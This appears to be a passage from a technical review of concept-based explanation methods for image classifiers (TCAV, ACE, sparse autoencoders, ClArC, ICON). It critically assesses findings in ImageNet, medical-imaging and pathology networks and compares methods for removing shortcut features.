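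Language models can take over the whole task. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) adapts a method from research on language models to sparse autoencoders for images. The method divides each image into a grid, and a captioning model describes every cell. A language model receives the captions from five images that strongly activate a direction, along with the response in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and proposes what the direction represents. Given only this explanation and the captions from ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, a language model then predicts the response in every cell. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

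This test is more demanding than asking whether nine pictures look alike because it requires prediction, but it has some of the same weaknesses as the human tasks. Suppose a direction responds only to striped animals, and the language model explains it as "animals". Most random images from a varied collection contain no animals, so predictions based on that overly broad explanation would still be high for the right images and low for the others. Photographs of horses and dogs would reveal the mistake, but a sample of five random images may not include any. Correlation also ignores scale, so predictions of 5, 4, 0 and 0 get a perfect score when the real responses are 10, 8, 0 and 0.

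The judge also receives only captions, not the pictures. A direction that responds to a certain contrast or a fine texture would get a low score if the captions didn't mention that feature, even if people could see it at once. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that grid cell size strongly affects the explanations. They also checked their score in a survey.

They then compared the new score with the usual measures for sparse autoencoders, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds activations, how few directions it uses at once, and how similar its directions are to each other. These measures didn't correlate with the new score or with one another. Noise in the automatic score could partly explain this, but a low reconstruction error evidently can't replace a test of whether people understand the directions.

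An automatic judge should at least agree with people, but this test carries over the flaws of the task people were given. If people chose between two extreme photographs, some may have found the right one by ruling out the other. A judge trained to match their choices would also score those answers as understanding, and it could rate a channel as easy to understand when people can't predict its response to more ordinary images.

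## What the methods have found in real models

Developers usually want to know what a working classifier relies on and whether that is acceptable. Researchers have used TCAV, ACE and sparse autoencoders to study this in ImageNet classifiers and medical networks. Nobody knew the right answers in advance, so how far we can trust a finding depends on how else the researchers checked it.

### ImageNet classifiers

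Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception-v3 with concepts for colours, textures, objects, gender and race. Most people could have guessed many of the results without looking at the networks. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. These results are a basic check that the method works.

For the class "dumbbell", the concept "arms" scored higher than the other concepts, with only 30 pictures per concept. Google researchers had found something similar in 2015, when their synthetic image for a dumbbell unit included an arm holding the weight. That image did not depend on anyone's choice of example photographs, so the two methods are unlikely to share the same error. The collages that compared two networks on "barbell" also revealed a concept for hands lifting weights. These results don't show whether a network would miss a dumbbell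 lying on the floor. Photographs of dumbbells without arms could have tested this.

Kim and colleagues also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group to "ping-pong ball", although the networks had been given no labels for gender or race. Other researchers had already reported the ping-pong result from qualitative evidence, but the apron result was new. The race concept had a stronger influence near the end of the network, where a score reflects a more direct effect on the prediction.

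The apron result is plausible. Photographs of aprons often show someone wearing one, and if most of those people are women, their appearance helps predict the label. But the same correlation could give "female" a high score in a network that did not use gender, as happened with colour in the network that classified red and green bars. Comparing the network's accuracy on aprons worn by men and by women would have tested this more directly. Kim and colleagues presented the finding as a bias and did not try to correct it.

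Using ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues found that players' jerseys ranked above the ball for the class "basketball", which few people would have thought to test. They saw a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they inspected, which explains how the network could have learned to rely on jerseys. But common features don't always rank high. Nearly every photograph of a police van shows asphalt, yet asphalt was unimportant for that class, while the lettering "Police" was important. Asphalt appears with many other vehicles too, so it wouldn't help a network tell a police van from a cab.

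The pasting test gives the jersey result some further support, because Inception-v3 recognised "basketball" in the images with pasted jersey patches. Those images also contained the class's other top concepts, so the jerseys alone may not have been enough for the network to recognise the class. The ranking is also based on TCAV scores, which ignore the size of an effect, so the ball could still matter more. Testing the network on photographs of a basketball alone, or of players in similar jerseys playing another sport, would show how much it depends on each.

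### A network that grades eye disease

Kim and colleagues also studied a network that grades photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can cause blindness. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Doctors base the grade on signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment. The researchers wanted to know whether the network used the same signs, and they discussed the results with a doctor.

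At grade 4, the network seemed to rely on the signs that doctors look for. Those signs had high TCAV scores, and a sign that isn't relevant to the grade had a low one. At grade 1, the scores partly disagreed with medical practice. The expected sign had a high score, but so did a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. The network also often graded grade 1 cases as grade 2, which Kim and colleagues consider consistent with the unexpected score.

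The high score for the aneurysm concept at grade 1 doesn't explain why the network mistook mild cases for moderate ones rather than the reverse. The score means that more of the concept would raise the logit for grade 1. Taken alone, that would lead the network to grade moderate cases as mild, the opposite of the error it made. To explain the actual error, we would need to know whether the concept raises the logit for grade 2 even more in mild cases. The score and the errors do both suggest that the network separates the two grades poorly.

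The doctor said she would like the network to give this sign less weight at grade 1. Kim and colleagues had no way to do that and suggested only that TCAV could help experts find and fix such errors. Other researchers later developed methods that use a CAV to make this kind of change.

### Concepts in tissue slides

Sparse autoencoders let a pathologist look through a network's concepts without first choosing which ones to test. Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, trained one on activations from CONCH, a network pretrained on pathology images. The activations came from 7.7 million patches of scanned tissue in two collections, Camelyon16 (breast cancer that has spread) and PANDA (prostate cancer). Only 74 of the autoencoder's 2,048 directions were ever active.

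For each direction, the researchers selected the ten patches with the strongest response from a pool of 20,000, half normal and half from tumours. A pathologist judged from these grids that 75% of the concepts found in Camelyon16 and 86% of those in PANDA showed a single pathology feature. Five of the 74 concepts were artefacts. As with any grid of top examples, the judgement may not hold for patches with a weaker response.

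Sun and colleagues then trained a new classifier, ProtoMIL, that uses only the concept amounts. Its logit for class *c* is

$$\text{logit}_c = \sum_i \sum_p w_{ci}\, a_p\, h_{pi} + b_c$$

where $h_{pi}$ is the amount of concept *i* in patch *p*, $a_p$ is the weight that the classifier gives to the patch, and $w_{ci}$ is the weight of the concept for the class. Adding up the terms for one concept gives its contribution to the logit. In the prostate classifier, three of the ten largest contributors had no diagnostic value. They represented blurred regions and the edges of the tissue.

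The researchers set the artefacts and other irrelevant concepts to zero and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on Camelyon16 rose from 90.7% to 92.6%, but the AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.913. On PANDA, accuracy stayed at 91.6% and the AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.964. The Camelyon16 test set has only about 130 slides, so the gain in accuracy there amounts to two or three more slides classified correctly.

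Retraining showed that the classifier didn't need these concepts, but not that they had done any harm. A shortcut causes trouble mainly when the classifier is used on slides from other sources. Here the test slides came from the same collections as the training slides, so blur and tissue edges were probably equally informative in both.

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, did test this. They wanted a classifier to predict whether prostate cancer would return within five years without relying on how a laboratory had prepared and scanned the tissue. They used 8,141 tissue samples, each with two images made under different conditions, and trained a linear classifier on sparse features to tell the two kinds of image apart. Because both images showed the same tissue, any feature that distinguished them had to reflect the preparation or the scanner rather than the patient. They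 set the features that best distinguished the two kinds to zero and trained the relapse classifier on the remaining features, using only one kind of image.

Removing these features improved predictions on images made under other conditions. This is better evidence than an expert's opinion of a grid, because the researchers predicted a specific benefit and then measured it. However, the best number of features to remove depended on whether the new images resembled the training images, so a hospital with a new scanner might need some of its own patient records to choose the number.

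In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) tested whether a network uses the concepts its sparse features are named after. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how its glands are arranged, with patterns numbered 3 to 5 in order of severity. The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on biopsies, then adjusted it so that small sets of features would predict where pathologists had outlined six kinds of structure. This named 69 of the 2,048 features. A separate network graded the tissue using all 2,048 features.

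Without retraining, the features named for cribriform (sieve-like) glands detected these glands in biopsies from another hospital with an AUC of 0.849. To test whether the grading network depended on the named features, the researchers set the features for one pattern at a time to zero. Predictions of that pattern fell by 49% to 98%. Each named set had a larger effect than any of 20 random sets of unnamed features that were equally large and equally active.

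This comparison rules out that removing any few dozen features would do the same damage. It isn't a very strict test, because a set no different from the others would still rank first out of 21 about 5% of the time. Most unnamed features also have little to do with any one pattern, so a stricter comparison would use unnamed features that predict the pattern about as well as the named ones. Where the drop was only 49%, about half of the predictions remained without the named features, so explaining them by the named structures leaves out much of what the network used.

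### Using a CAV to correct a network

If a CAV correctly represents an artefact, we can use it to make a network rely less on that artefact. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares two ways of doing this with three other methods. Both CAV methods start from a CAV trained on images with and without the artefact. These images all come from the same class because a CAV trained on both classes could include more than the artefact. For example, if most faces with a watermark are smiling, the CAV would include the smile, and the correction would remove some of what the network needs.

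The simpler method, P-ClArC, inserts a step into the network that replaces each activation *a* with

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v + (v \cdot z)\,v$$

where *v* is the CAV, with length 1, and *z* is the average activation of images without the artefact. Suppose *v* is (1, 0) and *z* is (0.2, 1). An image with the artefact and an activation of (3, 2) becomes (0.2, 2), and so does an image without it that started at (0.1, 2). The later layers can no longer tell the two apart. If the first number also carried information about the correct class, that information is gone as well.

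The other method, RR-ClArC, uses the kind of penalty that Pahde and colleagues tried on band-aids. Its full form is

$$\lambda \left( \nabla \left[ m \cdot h(a) \right] \cdot v \right)^2$$

where *h(a)* is the list of logits and *m* contains one number per class. Setting an entry of *m* to zero exempts that class. In principle, this could do what the doctor wanted for the eye-disease network, by penalising sensitivity to the aneurysm at grade 1 and leaving the other grades alone.

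#### The comparison

Delzer and Bender used five image collections, each with an irrelevant feature that a network could use as a shortcut:

- In Squares, a computer-generated set, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- In Smiling, the shortcut is how opaque a watermark is.
- In Blond, it is the person's gender.
- In Camelyon17, the task is to find cancer in tissue, and the shortcut is a colour tint that differs between two hospitals.
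- In Follicles, the task is to tell whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow, and the shortcut is its size.

The researchers kept the natural correlation in Follicles and made two versions of each of the other datasets, with 1,000 images per version. The shortcut feature appeared in 2% of one class and 98% of the other in the symmetric version, and in 50% of one class and 2% of the other in the asymmetric version. In both versions, the rarest combinations of class and shortcut had only eight training images and two for choosing settings.

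They trained one ResNet-18 for each version and measured its accuracy on each of the four combinations of class and shortcut. The average of these four accuracies is low if the network fails whenever the shortcut points to the wrong class. The table shows this average, in per cent, before and after correction.

| Images | None | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
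| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
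| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

Group DRO gives more weight in training to the combinations of class and shortcut on which the network does worst, and DFR retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of each combination. Neither method uses explanations. CFKD generates altered versions of the training images that change the network's prediction, and a teacher checks whether the true class has changed too. If only the shortcut has changed, CFKD adds the image to the training set with its original label.

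Averaged over the nine rows, the two CAV methods raised accuracy from 65% to 75% (P-ClArC) and 79% (RR-ClArC), and P-ClArC improved every network. CFKD reached 84%, Group DRO 71% and DFR 69%. Unlike the other methods, CFKD had help from a teacher network, which stood in for a human expert and had been trained on images without the shortcut correlation. Bender also led the earlier work that introduced CFKD, so a comparison by other researchers would be useful.

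Some of the differences are too small to interpret. Each row comes from a single network, and the Follicles test set has only about 12 images of small growing follicles. One more correct answer among them raises the average by about two points.

Gender was the hardest shortcut for the CAV methods, perhaps because a network can recognise it from many cues, such as beards and make-up, that don't lie along one direction. On the asymmetric version of Blond, RR-ClArC raised average accuracy by only 2.4 points, but it raised accuracy on the worst combination from 40.6% to 66.1%.

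#### Finding the images with the artefact

These results depend on someone having already labelled which training images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender also tried to get the labels automatically with SpRAy, which uses relevance maps to group images that the network classifies for similar reasons. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine networks, and usually had to pick out the groups by eye. On Blond, SpRAy grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. On the symmetric version of Camelyon17, black bars across a few images hid the difference in tint. The background colour and the black bars could both be real shortcuts that the researchers had not planned, but they did not test this.

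RR-ClArC became unreliable with SpRAy's labels. On Follicles it averaged 68.8%, lower than the 72.5% before any correction. Another problem was that the rare combinations had too few images for choosing reliably between hundreds of settings. The choice could go wrong even with correct labels on Follicles, which had more of these images than the other collections. P-ClArC scored 76.6% there with an SVM vector, which had done best on the images set aside for choosing settings. A pattern-CAV would have reached 81.1% with all other settings the same. Pattern-CAVs did better most of the time, which independently supports Pahde and colleagues' case for them.

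A successful correction is also evidence that the original concept finding was right. If reducing the network's sensitivity along the "watermark" CAV stops it from failing on images with a misleading watermark, then the CAV probably represented the watermark and the network probably relied on it. Some of the improvement could come from the extra training, so repeating the correction with a random vector in place of the CAV would be a useful comparison.

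### When a finding is surprising

Most published findings agree with what the researchers expected or suspected. Analyses that give incoherent scores are less likely to be published, so the published cases probably make the methods look more reliable than they are. The melanoma network whose CAVs for clinical signs barely detected those signs is a rare exception. Agreement with expectations is also weak evidence, because people seldom look for errors in results they expected. Surprising results are more useful if they are true, but they need confirmation from a method that doesn't share their weaknesses.

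*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) provides two examples from brain scans. ICON takes a list of concepts and the correct answer, and calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each explains. When two overlap, it assigns the shared part to the stronger one. Unlike TCAV and ACE, it also reports how much variation none of them explains.

One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people using brain images with an accuracy of 60.0%, where guessing would give 50%. ICON linked the network's output mainly to the person's sex, which was correlated with binge drinking in the data. When the researchers retrained the network on a subset in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, a loss of about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The smaller training set may have caused some of the drop, and a random subset of the same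 size would have been a useful comparison. Even so, the result makes the claim that the network detected brain damage from heavy drinking much harder to defend.

The other network estimated a person's age from a scan, with an average error of 2.9 years. Linear classifiers and regressions trained on its output suggested that it also reflected employment status, sex and household income. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the output to age and less than 1% to all the other concepts together, leaving about 22% unexplained. Employment status is easy to predict from any good estimate of age because people retire, so its high rank didn't necessarily mean that the network used any other information about employment.

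Rane and colleagues checked eight concepts in two further ways. For the six where it was possible, they compared the network's errors on people with unusual values of the concept to its errors on a matched group, and found no significant difference. They also tested whether the output was still related to each concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. It was still related to three, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age. These did not include employment, sex or income. Someone who relied only on the first analysis could have published a surprising and probably false claim about what the network had learned.

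They did not use CAVs on the brain scans, but they did use them on a skin-cancer network trained without any images of a particular microscope artefact. When they added the artefact to the images used for the analysis, its CAV scores stayed high, while ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers. The CAV scores may not be entirely wrong, since a network can respond to something that was absent from its training images. ICON could also miss a weak shortcut that is closely correlated with the correct answer, because it would credit the correct answer instead. Still, a high CAV score in such a case is not enough to conclude that the network learned a shortcut.

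*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on 16 networks trained to detect a known skin sign. TCAV identified the correct concept for 11 of the networks, while generated images that varied the sign identified it for all 16. Changing the images therefore seems a good way to check a surprising TCAV score, provided a generator can vary the concept without changing too much else.

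The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes TCAV as still mainly a research tool in that field. It recommends testing CAVs on examples from other hospitals or scanners and including concepts that should have no effect. The irrelevant sign at grade 4 was such a concept for the eye-disease network, and its low score makes the high scores of the other signs more convincing.
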